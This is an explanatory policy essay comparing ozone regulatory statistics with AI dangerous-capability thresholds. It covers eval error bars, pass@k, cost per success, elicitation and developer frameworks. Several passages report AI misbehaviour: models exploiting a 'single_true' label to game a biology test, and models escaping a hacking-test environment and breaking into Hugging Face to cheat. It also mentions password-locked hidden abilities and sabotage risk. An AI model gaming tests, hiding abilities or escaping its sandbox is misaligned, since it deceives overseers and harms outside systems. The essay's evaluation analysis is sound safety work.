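Thompson, Cox and colleagues (2000), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing Formulations for U.S. Environmental Regulatory Standards for Ozone*, extended this analysis to the 1979 rule and the 1997 rule, which used eight-hour averages. They began with a simplified region in which the daily peaks at every monitor are independent draws from the same distribution. They assumed that the square root of the daily peak is normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and this assumption fitted their data from Chicago and Southern California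 reasonably well.

If the ozone season has K days and the limit is c, the expected number of days above the limit is

θ = K × [1 − Φ((√c − μ) / σ)]

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. The 1979 rule requires θ to be at most 1. Rearranging gives

μ + σ × Φ⁻¹((K − 1) / K) ≤ √c

The left-hand side is a percentile of the distribution, so the 1979 rule implicitly limits a percentile that depends on the length of the season. Southern California's season lasts all year, so the limit applies to the 99.7th percentile. Chicago's runs for 214 days, from April to October, so the limit there applies to the 99.5th. The 1997 rule, based on the fourth-highest day, limits approximately the (K − 3)/(K + 1) percentile for a season of K days, which is the 98.9th in Southern California and the 98.1th in Chicago.

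Variability matters more than the season. Because σ multiplies a large number in the formula, a region with erratic ozone needs a much lower typical level to comply. In the data from 1989 to 1991, σ for the one-hour peaks was 0.065 in Southern California and 0.044 in Chicago. With those values, a region like Southern California would exactly meet the 1979 limit with a median daily peak of about 0.028 parts per million, and a region like Chicago with a median of about 0.054. Thompson and colleagues consider this unequal treatment, since EPA intended one national standard. That seems right if ordinary days do the damage, but if rare peaks do, a region with more erratic ozone should have a lower typical level.

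The formula also explains why Chicago would almost certainly fail the 1997 rule but have little chance of failing the 1979 one. On the square-root scale, Chicago's average one-hour peak was 2.9 standard deviations below the limit of 0.12, more than the 2.6 the 1979 rule requires. Its average eight-hour peak was 1.9 standard deviations below the limit of 0.08, less than the 2.1 the 1997 rule requires. Chicago's ozone stays fairly high for hours but rarely spikes, so its eight-hour peaks were only slightly lower than its one-hour peaks, while the eight-hour limit was a third lower than the one-hour limit.

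### Why more monitors make a violation likelier

Thompson and colleagues then tested the official procedure on an imaginary region with five independent monitors, a year-round season and Southern California's variability. The true average is 0.75 bad days a year at every monitor, so the region complies with the 1979 limit of one a year.

The official procedure takes the three-year average at each monitor and uses the highest. In this region, the highest average has an expected value of 1.37, almost double the true average, and officials have a 66% chance of wrongly declaring a violation. A single monitor with the true average has only a 19% chance of recording four or more bad days in three years. But the region passes only if all five monitors pass, and the chance of that is about 0.81^5, or roughly 34%. With ten independent monitors, it would be about 12%. In the paper's words, "a region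 is punished for having more sites", which gives a state that wants to pass a reason to measure less.

The alternative is to estimate θ by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values of μ and σ that make the whole set of 5,475 daily readings most probable and putting them into the formula for θ. The estimate is close to 0.75 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.07, compared with 0.45 for the official statistic. The chance that it wrongly exceeds 1 is essentially zero.

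This comparison favours the new estimate, because both methods use a cut-off of 1. If the true average were exactly 1, the new estimate would exceed the cut-off only about half the time, while the official procedure would find a violation about 89% of the time. Thompson and colleagues therefore suggest a cut-off of 0.85 for the estimate, which raises its chance of catching a region whose true average is 1 to 95%. By their variance formula, the region at 0.75 would then have about a 9% chance of failing, still far below 66%. The legal limit would remain 1, while the test's cut-off would depend on how much data there is and how much assurance the policy requires.

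The assumption of independence matters more. Monitors in the same region share the same weather, and in Chicago their correlation was about 0.8. In the paper's simulations, ten monitors with that correlation behaved like about five independent ones for the official statistic, which is why the example has five. For the maximum-likelihood estimate, they behaved like only one or two. If both methods have to catch 89% of regions that are exactly at the limit, the variance formula implies that the estimate would wrongly fail the region at 0.75 about 30% of the time with two effective monitors and about half the time with one. Both rates are still better than 66%, but most of the advantage is gone.

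When Thompson and colleagues also let the monitors differ in their averages and variability, the dirtiest sites dominated the official statistic. The researchers took this as further evidence against using the highest value. This criticism is less convincing, because the highest value will reveal a neighbourhood that really has worse air, whereas a pooled estimate will hide it among cleaner ones.

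The pooled estimate of rare peaks comes largely from ordinary days, so it also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. The paper mentions other data in which a lognormal distribution described the one-hour peaks better. That distribution produces more extreme values, so for those data the pooled estimate would make the air look cleaner than it was.

### Error bars on a test suite

A model's score on a suite of tasks is an estimate in the same sense. Evan Miller of Anthropic set out the statistics in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Miller treats the tasks as random draws from a much larger population that nobody has seen, and the model's average success rate over that population as the quantity of interest. The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from that quantity by chance. With n independent tasks and K attempts at each,

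standard error = √[(B + W / K) / n]

Here B is the variance between tasks, because some are harder for the model than others, and W is the average variance within a task, because attempts at the same task differ. Repeating attempts reduces only W's contribution to the total variance. In Miller's example, where success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, making two attempts per task instead of one cuts the total variance by a third and making four cuts it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

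In the earlier worked example, the model's true pass@1 on the 20 hacking tasks was 42%, and the cut-off was 50%. The spread of success rates gives B ≈ 0.160 and W ≈ 0.084.

| Attempts per task | Standard error for these 20 tasks | Standard error for the population of similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 points | 11.0 points |
| 5 | 2.9 points | 9.4 points |
| 100 | 0.6 points | 9.0 points |

After 2,000 attempts in all, the tester would know the model's success rate on these 20 tasks almost exactly. For the wider population of tasks, the 95% confidence interval would still run from about 24% to 60%, so the tester could not say which side of the cut-off the model was on.

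*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the broader universe of similar questions. It analyses the results of 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A policy worded only as "50% of tasks" doesn't specify which accuracy applies. Generalized accuracy is usually the relevant one for dangerous capabilities, because attackers do not choose their targets from the developer's test suite.

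The formula also assumes that tasks are independent, which is often unrealistic, as it was for Chicago's monitors. Many benchmarks ask several questions about the same passage, or the same question in several languages. A model that fails one is likely to fail the others, so each extra question adds little information. Miller calculated clustered standard errors, which allow for this, from Anthropic models' results on three benchmarks. They were 1.10 times the ordinary standard error on a set of English exam questions, 1.88 times on mathematics problems translated into several languages, and 3.05 times on a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. If the 20 hacking tasks came in five groups of four, each built on the same software, and the model always solved all or none of a group, the standard error from single attempts would double from 11 points to 22.

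Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Doing so can change the quantity being measured and make the estimate less precise. In one of the paper's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions with success rates spread evenly between one third and 1. At a temperature of zero, it always gives its more likely answer, so its average rises from 67% to 75% and the variance between questions becomes about five times as large.

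None of this mathematics is new. The review *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) treats evaluation on a limited set of inputs as the textbook problem of inferring a population mean. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that computes clustered standard errors and power calculations from evaluation results, and notes that every routine in it is decades old. Evaluators had lacked a tool that fits the way they store their results.

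*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) extends the approach to pass@k and to the chance that all k attempts succeed, deriving confidence intervals for both from a few attempts per task. The method fits a distribution to the success rates of all the tasks in the suite and calculates each statistic from the fitted curve. It resembles the maximum-likelihood estimate for ozone, which also uses every reading instead of a yes-or-no count. It was more accurate than competing methods on real benchmark data, but it presumably shares the ozone estimate's weakness. When k is large, pass@k depends heavily on tasks that the model solves once in a hundred attempts. A few attempts per task show little about those, so the estimate relies on the assumed shape of the curve.

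A standard error lets a developer turn a threshold into a verifiable standard. Guttorp's 2006 paper suggests fixing one error rate at a level where harm is serious and the other at a level with no evidence of harm, with a grey area between the two levels. Suppose a policy treats a true success rate of 50% as dangerous and 30% as safe, and allows a 5% chance of error at each. A tester would need about 62 independent tasks, with one attempt at each, and would declare a crossing if the model solved 25 or more. The test's cut-off would then be about 40%, below the policy's danger level of 50%. Narrowing the grey area to between 40% and 50% would raise the number of tasks needed to about 265. A suite of 20 tasks could not meet the 5% error limits in either case.

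### No agreed quantity for dangerous capability

All these calculations require a definite underlying quantity. Ozone concentration is one, because anybody with a calibrated instrument can measure it on any street. The average number of days above 0.12 ppm at a given place therefore means the same thing to EPA and to the city of Houston. "The model's average success rate on hacking tasks" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies which tasks belong to the population and in what proportions.

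Leaving out the impossible tasks raised the earlier suite's score from 42% to 60%, and a bigger suite would not settle which score is right. If two developers each tested the same model once on 1,000 independent tasks, one with impossible tasks in the same proportion and one without, they would get 42% and 60%, give or take 3 points. With a 50% cut-off, they would reach opposite verdicts with high statistical confidence. Both would have correctly estimated the quantity they measured, but their error bars would not reflect the difference between the two quantities.

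*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) objects more generally that an average over tasks "changes arbitrarily with the sampling of tasks", and that models with quite different strengths can have the same average. It proposes that evaluators estimate how success declines as tasks get harder. This would help in the case of the two developers, because the impossible tasks would affect only the far end of the curve. But evaluators would need to agree on a scale of difficulty. On one of NIST's benchmarks, a set of hard science questions, the difficulty the question writers assigned was only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

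Even an agreed population of tasks might not represent the danger. The ability to attack a real power company, for example, is a construct, which *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford's AIMS lab, defines as a property that we can't observe and can only measure through test items. More items and better estimators reduce the error in measuring performance on tasks like those in the test, but they don't show whether success on those tasks reflects that ability.

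Test tasks are not a random sample either. Guttorp describes a similar problem with ozone monitors. States look for high readings and tend to close stations that consistently show low ones, so the network's readings misrepresent the air people breathe. Evaluators change the population of tasks in the same way when they drop those that every model solves or that none does, and the usual standard error does not account for this.

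Deming would have rejected the search for a true value behind the test. A regulator can partly meet his objection by writing down the population that the test samples from. For OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity, it could list several hundred real systems that experts consider hardened and critical, draw 60 at random, and give the model a fixed budget to attack a copy of each. The underlying quantity would be the model's average success rate across all the listed systems. The standard error would be legitimate because the draw was random, and experts could argue about the list before anyone knew the result. This would be much harder for biological weapons, because nobody has a list of the ways in which a model might help a novice, and testers can't let anyone complete the work.

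Such a standard could still give supporters of a fixed rule most of what they want. Although Bisgaard and Hunter did more than most to promote error rates, they thought the final regulation should contain only measured quantities, because a limit on an unobservable average invites disputes over interpretation. In the example with 62 tasks, the policy would give the danger level, the safe level and the 5% error rates as its reasons, and the binding rule would be "25 or more solved". A court could enforce that rule, and critics could check whether 25 was the right number.

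Stating the error rates would not have fixed the 1979 ozone limit, however. Its underlying quantity was clearly defined, and with enough monitors officials could have estimated it as precisely as they liked, but that quantity left out the long, moderate exposures that later led EPA to replace the limit.

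## The case for counting the best performance a model can be made to give

A model's average success rate can also understate the danger, because an attacker who fails 49 times and breaks in on the 50th attempt has still broken in. Some people therefore want a capability threshold to apply to the best performance anyone could get out of the model, with retries, better tools and more money.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats test results as lower bounds on a model's abilities, as OpenAI does. Safeguards must at least cover the abilities a test has demonstrated, but nobody can be sure how much further they need to go. A model may fail a test because of a clumsy prompt or a small budget, so a policy that treats scores as the model's full ability will tend to miss cases where a model has crossed the threshold.

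### When retries should count

How many attempts to count depends on the attacker's situation. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) write that retries are valuable in hacking when the attacker can tell that an attempt has worked and can start again from the same position. Someone looking for a flaw in a program on their own computer can do both, because a working attack gives obvious access and a failed one leaves the copy unchanged. For such cases, Wei and colleagues use pass@k, which counts a success if any of k attempts works. They set k to 1 when each failure changes the target, as with a live login page that locks the account after several wrong passwords.

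Experiments confirm that extra attempts help more when a model can check its answers. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models submit repeated answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic problems. The extra submissions raised the share of questions solved by 25.2 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they did not. Even the smaller gain is generous, because the researchers gave credit for any correct submission, including ones the model later abandoned. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most of their benchmarks.

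METR's example protocol for testing autonomous models gives building a bioweapon as a task where one success among many parallel attempts is what matters. For such tasks, it suggests giving the model ten times the usual budget and letting it decide how to divide that between retries and one long effort. That makes sense for a group with a trained biologist who can pick out the good attempt. But it also counts successes that a novice working alone couldn't pick out, and each failure in the laboratory uses up the novice's time and materials. The same task may therefore need a different statistic for each kind of attacker.

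Long operations need reliability at every step. METR's tasks are mostly routine computer work that a model would have to do reliably to gather resources and become hard to shut down. METR averages over attempts because a model that succeeds at such tasks only 10% of the time has almost no chance of completing dozens in a row. Even a model with a 90% chance of success at each step would complete 24 independent steps only 8% of the time. In December 2025, Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on about 80% of attempts at single hacking tasks in two categories but completed none of the multi-stage scenarios.

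According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GPT-5.5 finished a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a 20% success rate would require about 95% reliability at each one. On this task, GPT-5.5 would fall below a threshold set at a 50% average success rate but would cross one set at a single success in ten attempts. Which rule is better depends on whether the company would notice the first failed intrusion and lock the attacker out.

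### Expected cost per success

Neither rule considers what an attempt costs. In December 2025, Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposed reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, so

expected cost per success = c / p

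A model that succeeds 2% of the time at $50 an attempt costs an average of $50 / 0.02 = $2,500 per success. Many criminals could afford that, so a 2% success rate can still be dangerous. Some would need to spend more, because $2,500 buys 50 attempts, which give a 64% chance of at least one success. A 95% chance would take 149 attempts, which cost $7,450.

The table compares two invented policies. A model crosses the threshold under the first if its success rate reaches 10%, and under the second if a success costs $3,000 or less. The first two rows are hypothetical, and the others are Irregular's published results for a leading model of the time.

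| Task | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Expected cost per success | Crossed at 10% success? | Crossed at $3,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical, cheap attempts | 2% | $50 | $2,500 | No | Yes |
| Hypothetical, expensive attempts | 20% | $1,000 | $5,000 | Yes | No |
| Exploiting misused cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 | No | Yes |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 | No | Yes |

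The two policies give different results in every row. The network task had more than twice the success rate of the cryptography task, but each success cost over four times as much.

When a model never succeeds, the formula gives no number, so Irregular asks testers to report how much they spent before giving up. A standard statistical rule puts the 95% upper limit on the success rate at about 3/n after n failures and no successes, so the expected cost per success is probably at least a third of what the tester spent. Spending $10,000 without a success suggests that an attacker would need to spend more than about $3,300 per success, while giving up after $2 provides almost no evidence that success is expensive.

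Testers also need to calculate the cost separately for each target. A 2% success rate across 50 systems could mean that each system is breached in one of every 50 attempts, or that one system is always breached and the other 49 never are. A criminal who will take any victim pays the same in both cases, but an attacker with a single target might succeed for $50 or might never succeed. Irregular recommends the measure mainly for the criminal, who has limited money, many possible victims and little to fear from failure. For a state attacking one well-guarded system, a failed attempt can alert the defenders or close off the route, so a high chance of success within a few attempts matters more.

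If prices fall, a model could cross a threshold set in dollars without changing. In Irregular's illustration, a task that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year. This is a problem if the threshold is meant to describe the model, but reasonable if it is meant to describe the danger, since more people can afford the attack. Reporting token counts alongside dollars would let readers update the cost as prices change.

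Irregular now uses cost per success to compare successive models. Its *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GPT-5.5 solved more multi-stage scenarios than GPT-5.4 at a lower cost per success. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GPT-5.6 Sol's cost per success was similar to GPT-5.5's or slightly higher.

### Getting the best out of a model

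Costs and success rates both depend on elicitation. METR (2024) gives the most detailed public guidance on it. Under this guidance, the tester starts with a version of the model trained to follow instructions and use tools, choosing the one that performs best if there are several, and gives it the best available scaffold. The tester then improves the setup on practice tasks before running it on the real test.

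Afterwards, someone reads the failed attempts and sorts them by cause. METR calls a failure spurious if it has little to do with the model's underlying ability and is easy to fix. Refusals are an example, because a small amount of further training usually removes them. The tester can fix a spurious failure and repeat the run, or count it as a success. Failures without an obvious fix, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical idea, still count as failures if the tester has made a real effort to prevent them on the practice tasks. If a model succeeds on 40 of 100 attempts and refuses on another 15, counting the refusals as successes raises its score from 40% to 55%, which could put it over a threshold.

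METR also wants the testers to declare that they know of no easy way to greatly improve the result and that their safety margin is large enough to cover later improvements. Ideally, another team would then try to beat their score. METR described these recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

The advice on budgets is now dated. In 2024, METR set the minimum budget at twice the cost of having a human do the task, and observed that models generally made poor use of much more. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this changed around November 2025, when newer models could make productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budgets. AISI's models solved about 8% of its tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average attempt at the higher limit cost only about $10.

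Attackers can improve a model with little money. Wei and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model anyone can download, on 36 hacking puzzles from a competition for high-school students. It solved 58% on a single attempt. With less than $36 of computing and no outside help, they raised its score to above 80%, a relative gain of more than 40%. Having the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure worked best. This beat plain retries, so even pass@k can understate what an attacker could achieve with the same money.

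They also trained the model on 33 of its own successful attempts, which improved its results on puzzles it had not practised. Training for longer raised its single-attempt score on the practice puzzles but made its attempts more alike, so it did worse when it had many tries. The best-performing version can therefore depend on whether an attacker has one attempt or ten, so a tester has to choose the number of attempts, k, before choosing the version.

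According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Early policies at Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for new tests when effective compute had grown fourfold and sixfold, respectively. Better elicitation could therefore improve an already tested model by more than the growth in compute that required new tests. Unless the developer retests the same model as techniques advance, its safety margin needs to allow for at least that much improvement.

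### Deciding when to stop

Critics object that "best obtainable" has no natural stopping point. A tester with another month, another tool or a better prompt might always get a higher score, so two teams could reach opposite verdicts on the same model because one worked harder. Their verdicts could also differ because they used different methods. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers built models that hid certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password, then tried several ways to recover them. Fine-tuning, or further training, worked best, so a team that relied on prompts could miss an ability that a team with training access would find.

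Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that testers need only be as capable as the attackers they stand in for. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, and each member is likely to be more skilled. When outsiders publish better techniques, the team can adopt them and repeat the test. This works while the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can still respond if the new result is worse. If the developer publishes the model or someone steals it, retesting comes too late, and no team can match the whole AI research community.

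If a model might leave the developer's control, the tester has to forecast how well it could perform with future techniques. *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* discusses a post whose author proposes estimating a range for that performance and acting if the 95% upper bound crosses the threshold. The post's author considers strict guarantees unachievable.

Evaluators have also suggested ways to decide when more effort is no longer worthwhile. Wei and colleagues suggest raising the number of attempts until the score stops rising, and publishing evidence that it has. AISI looks for the token budget with the lowest cost per success. That cost is high for small budgets, which rarely produce a success. It falls as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. METR suggests a practical limit of about a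 month and $2 million for an evaluation, and regards a month of unsuccessful elicitation as moderately good evidence that nobody else will find large gains cheaply.

These answers replace the literal "best obtainable" result with the best result that a particular kind of attacker could obtain at a particular cost, which people can test. The policy then has to describe the attacker. Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons partly does this by referring to people with basic technical backgrounds, but OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity doesn't describe the attacker.

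### Luck and the number of runs

Another objection is that the more times a model is tested, the better its best result is likely to be by chance, just as extra monitors made an ozone violation more likely. If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts, the chance of at least one success is 10% after 10 runs, 63% after 100 and nearly 100% after 1,000. METR rejects thresholds based on whether a model "does this at least once" because such results are very noisy and testers can rerun the evaluation until they like the outcome.

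Choosing the best of several setups causes the same problem. On the earlier suite of 20 hacking tasks, the model's true score was 42%, and a score measured from one attempt per task had a standard error of 6.5 points. If a tester tried ten equally good scaffolds and reported the highest score, that score would average about 52%, enough to cross the 50% cut-off by luck. METR's practice tasks prevent this, because the tester can use them to choose a scaffold, then run only that one on the real test.

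Retries need a different remedy. The policy can fix k in advance, and the tester can estimate pass@k from all the runs instead of looking for a single success. Wei and colleagues use the standard formula for this. If c of n runs succeed, the estimate for that task is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula gives the chance that k runs picked at random from the n include at least one success. For GPT-5.5's 2 successes in 10 attempts at the network attack, pass@5 comes to 1 − 56/252, or 78%. With 20 successes in 100 attempts, it would be 68%. Extra runs make the estimate more precise without pushing it upwards.

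Someone still has to choose k. *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* (Duvenaud, 2024) describes estimating a success rate from individual interactions, projecting it over the hundreds of thousands that a year of deployment might involve, and working back to a threshold. For example, to keep the chance of any success in 100,000 independent attempts below 5%, the success rate would have to be below about one in two million. A few hundred test runs could not confirm a rate that low, and even one success among them would be strong evidence of danger if people could easily retry the attack on that scale.

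### From the test to the real act

A model that succeeds in a test may also fail to help someone cause the actual harm. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a trial of mid-2025 models with 153 participants, AI had no significant effect on whether they completed multi-stage laboratory work. Newer models may help more in the lab, but a higher score for written protocols wouldn't prove that they do.

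The gap is smaller in cybersecurity, where the test and the attack can involve the same software. In one of Irregular's test suites, solving each challenge means breaking into a current, widely used system under controlled conditions. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models taking an internal hacking test had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. CSIS reports that the models were looking for information to help them cheat on the test.

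Even so, Irregular cautions that live systems have active defences and monitoring, which affect an attack's chance of success and its cost. Duvenaud wonders whether short tasks measure the hard part of a large attack at all, which may be staying consistent over time and waiting for the right moment.

Supporters can reply that tests may also understate the danger. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* points out that real attackers can use approaches the testers never thought of. This doesn't rebut the laboratory result, which shows the need for a better test. CSIS recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can accomplish with and without the model, and recording which physical obstacles remain. For biological weapons, a high best-of-many score on written protocols would then be a reason to run a laboratory trial with harmless materials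 before deciding whether the model has crossed the threshold.

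## The case for informed judgement over numerical triggers

Others would let responsible people, not a formula, decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, weighing its test scores with everything else they know about it. A doctor uses a blood test in a similar way, reading the result alongside the patient's symptoms and ordering another test if the two don't fit. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all make the decision roughly like this today, so we can examine real examples.

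### Tests that wear out

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that the results no longer distinguish between them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company retired both automated tests it had used to recognise High cyber capability because models had saturated them. One of the replacements, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can build attacks from 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

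A cut-off on a saturated test measures little. If OpenAI's policy had set the Critical level at 90% on ExploitBench, Astra would have crossed it, but so would any later model that can exploit the same known flaws, whether or not it can find new ones. Low scores are still informative, because a model that can't exploit a flaw it has been shown is unlikely to find and exploit one by itself. OpenAI draws this distinction in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Some tests can help rule out a crossing, but passing them does not establish one. As models improve, fewer tests can rule out a crossing, and the verdict depends more on slow work by experts.

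Scores can also be high for the wrong reason. On one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore suspects that familiarity with old flaws inflated the perfect score. In a biology test, models had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. The models were not told that exactly one would, but some interim versions worked it out from a label in the test software containing "single_true". A model that knows there is one right answer in five can score 20% by guessing, and OpenAI had set 30% as a warning sign. OpenAI's staff found the leak by analysing transcripts, and a formula applied only to the scores would have missed it.

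A number fixed in advance may also measure the wrong thing by the time somebody uses it. OpenAI used to test whether models could design DNA that binds strongly to certain proteins, grading the designs with another AI system's predictions. It treated a 90% win rate over an existing design program as the warning sign. OpenAI has retired this test too, partly because a better score might increasingly mean that the model had learned to copy the grader's mistakes.

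The link between scores and harm is weak even for new tests. OpenAI tests for Critical biological capability by asking models to predict how mutations affect a well-studied human protein, which is not itself a threat. The cut-off is an average R² of 0.60, where R² measures how well predictions match laboratory results and 1 is a perfect match. Astra's best result was 0.40. OpenAI chose the cut-off after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admits that "setting an indicative threshold for this task is difficult". Nobody could show that a model scoring 0.61 is materially more dangerous than one scoring 0.59. The cut-off is therefore more useful for prompting a close expert review than for determining its outcome.

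Supporters of a fixed rule can accept most of this. They would replace a saturated test with a harder one, as the EPA replaced its one-hour ozone limit, and keep the rule. The case for judgement is strongest between revisions, when a new model has an ability that the written tests don't cover and somebody has to decide within a week what to do about it.

### What the developers write down

The table sets out what each company's current framework fixes in advance and what it leaves to the company's own people.

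| Developer | Written in advance | Left open | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Capability levels in words, and an indicative score for each automated test | How to weigh those scores against other evidence | Company leaders, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group |
| Anthropic | Capability levels in words, and the topics a risk report must cover | Which tests matter, and what results they must show | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy |
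| Google | Critical levels in words, and an alert threshold below each | What evidence shows that a model past the alert is still far from the critical level | Google, after a closer assessment |

At OpenAI, staff compile the automated results into a Capabilities Report, along with anything else that should affect how the Safety Advisory Group interprets them. The group may seek independent expert opinion but doesn't have to. A committee of OpenAI's board oversees the leaders' decisions. OpenAI publishes its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's SB 53. In it, OpenAI again reserves the right to a "holistic judgment", so the promise that California could enforce is largely one to exercise judgement.

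Anthropic moved further from numerical triggers in February 2026. Version 3 of its policy introduced risk reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Each report must describe the ways a model could cause catastrophe, the test results and other evidence, and the safeguards in place. It must also discuss whether Anthropic believes it has crossed a threshold, and explain why the benefits justify any remaining risk. Staff experts write the draft and colleagues look for gaps before the two executives decide. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board, must also approve the report if its case relies heavily on competitors' models being just as risky.

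Outside review is required only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. The trust can request a review at any time. Anthropic acknowledges as a weakness of the approach that one company's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

Two weeks before the new policy took effect, Anthropic had announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. It added that reaching this conclusion required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic didn't want to rely on those assessments alone, so it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. This is a sensible way to handle an uncertain conclusion, because the company does the extra analysis whether or not it decides that the model crossed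 the threshold.

GovAI describes another reason for the change. Under the old policy, declaring a crossing could require Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause, which gave it an incentive not to declare one. Under version 3, Anthropic has less to lose by acknowledging a crossing, but doing so also achieves less because the company no longer commits to adopting the strongest safeguards unilaterally. GovAI's main complaint about the new reports is that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to withhold.

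### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

OpenAI's decision on Astra is the best-documented example of a developer judging that a model has crossed a threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a crossing, a conclusion it had reached only the night before from a few days of evaluations and expert assessments. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI still wrote only that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, it found that Astra had crossed it.

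OpenAI acted on the suspicion well before the finding. From 7 August, it monitored every use of Astra that involved tools, such as running code or browsing the web. On 18 August, many training and testing jobs were still on hold until stricter security was in place. Smaller-scale training continued under the new controls, and on 28 August OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had held back.

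The written policy was less clear about what OpenAI must do when it only suspects that a model has crossed a threshold. Its 2025 framework requires it to halt development of Critical models, but a model that is only forecast to reach Critical needs extra safeguards, not a halt. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, however, OpenAI writes that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule a crossing out. The duty to halt began on 7 August if "cannot rule out" counts as a crossing, and on 1 September if it doesn't. OpenAI had also expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August it was still promising to do so.

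A model is Critical if it meets either of the definition's two conditions. The table shows the wording of the first condition, on zero-day exploits, next to the evidence OpenAI published.

| Words in the definition | Evidence about Astra |
|---|---|
| "functional zero-day exploits" | Working attacks on a browser and an operating-system kernel, using flaws that Astra discovered |
| "of all severity levels" | Both attacks were severe, but OpenAI gives no breakdown by severity |
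| "many hardened real-world critical systems" | The browser and the kernel, plus successes on other real software in tests by OpenAI and Irregular |
| "without human intervention" | Experts supervised the browser and kernel tests but could not offer knowledge or ideas |

The browser and kernel tests probably mattered most to the decision. They are the only ones OpenAI describes as designed to show whether Astra could develop zero-day exploits for hardened targets on its own. ExploitBench could not show this, because the model is given the location of the flaws. A newer version, with 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, gave some support because Astra found and used two unknown flaws along the way. OpenAI writes that "all together, our investigation has led us to conclude" that Astra is Critical, without ranking these results.

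For the expert-led tests, OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools. Astra could search the web and divide the work among up to 64 copies of itself. After 29 hours it took control of a computer through the browser. The experts then found that this build of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. In the kernel test, Astra turned an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine in less than 12 hours. On 1 September OpenAI said this attack combined several flaws, but the system card says it used only one.

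Informed judgement can catch flaws in a test that a fixed rule would miss. Under a rule that counted any successful break-in, the one after 29 hours would have counted as a success even though the target was missing protections. The experts noticed this, set a fairer test and got a more convincing result.

Irregular's tests pointed the opposite way. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI did not mention these results on 1 September but published them in the system card two days later. Neither OpenAI's definition nor its summary of Irregular's work explains the difference between "hardened" and "fully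 hardened", so readers cannot tell whether the two sets of tests conflict.

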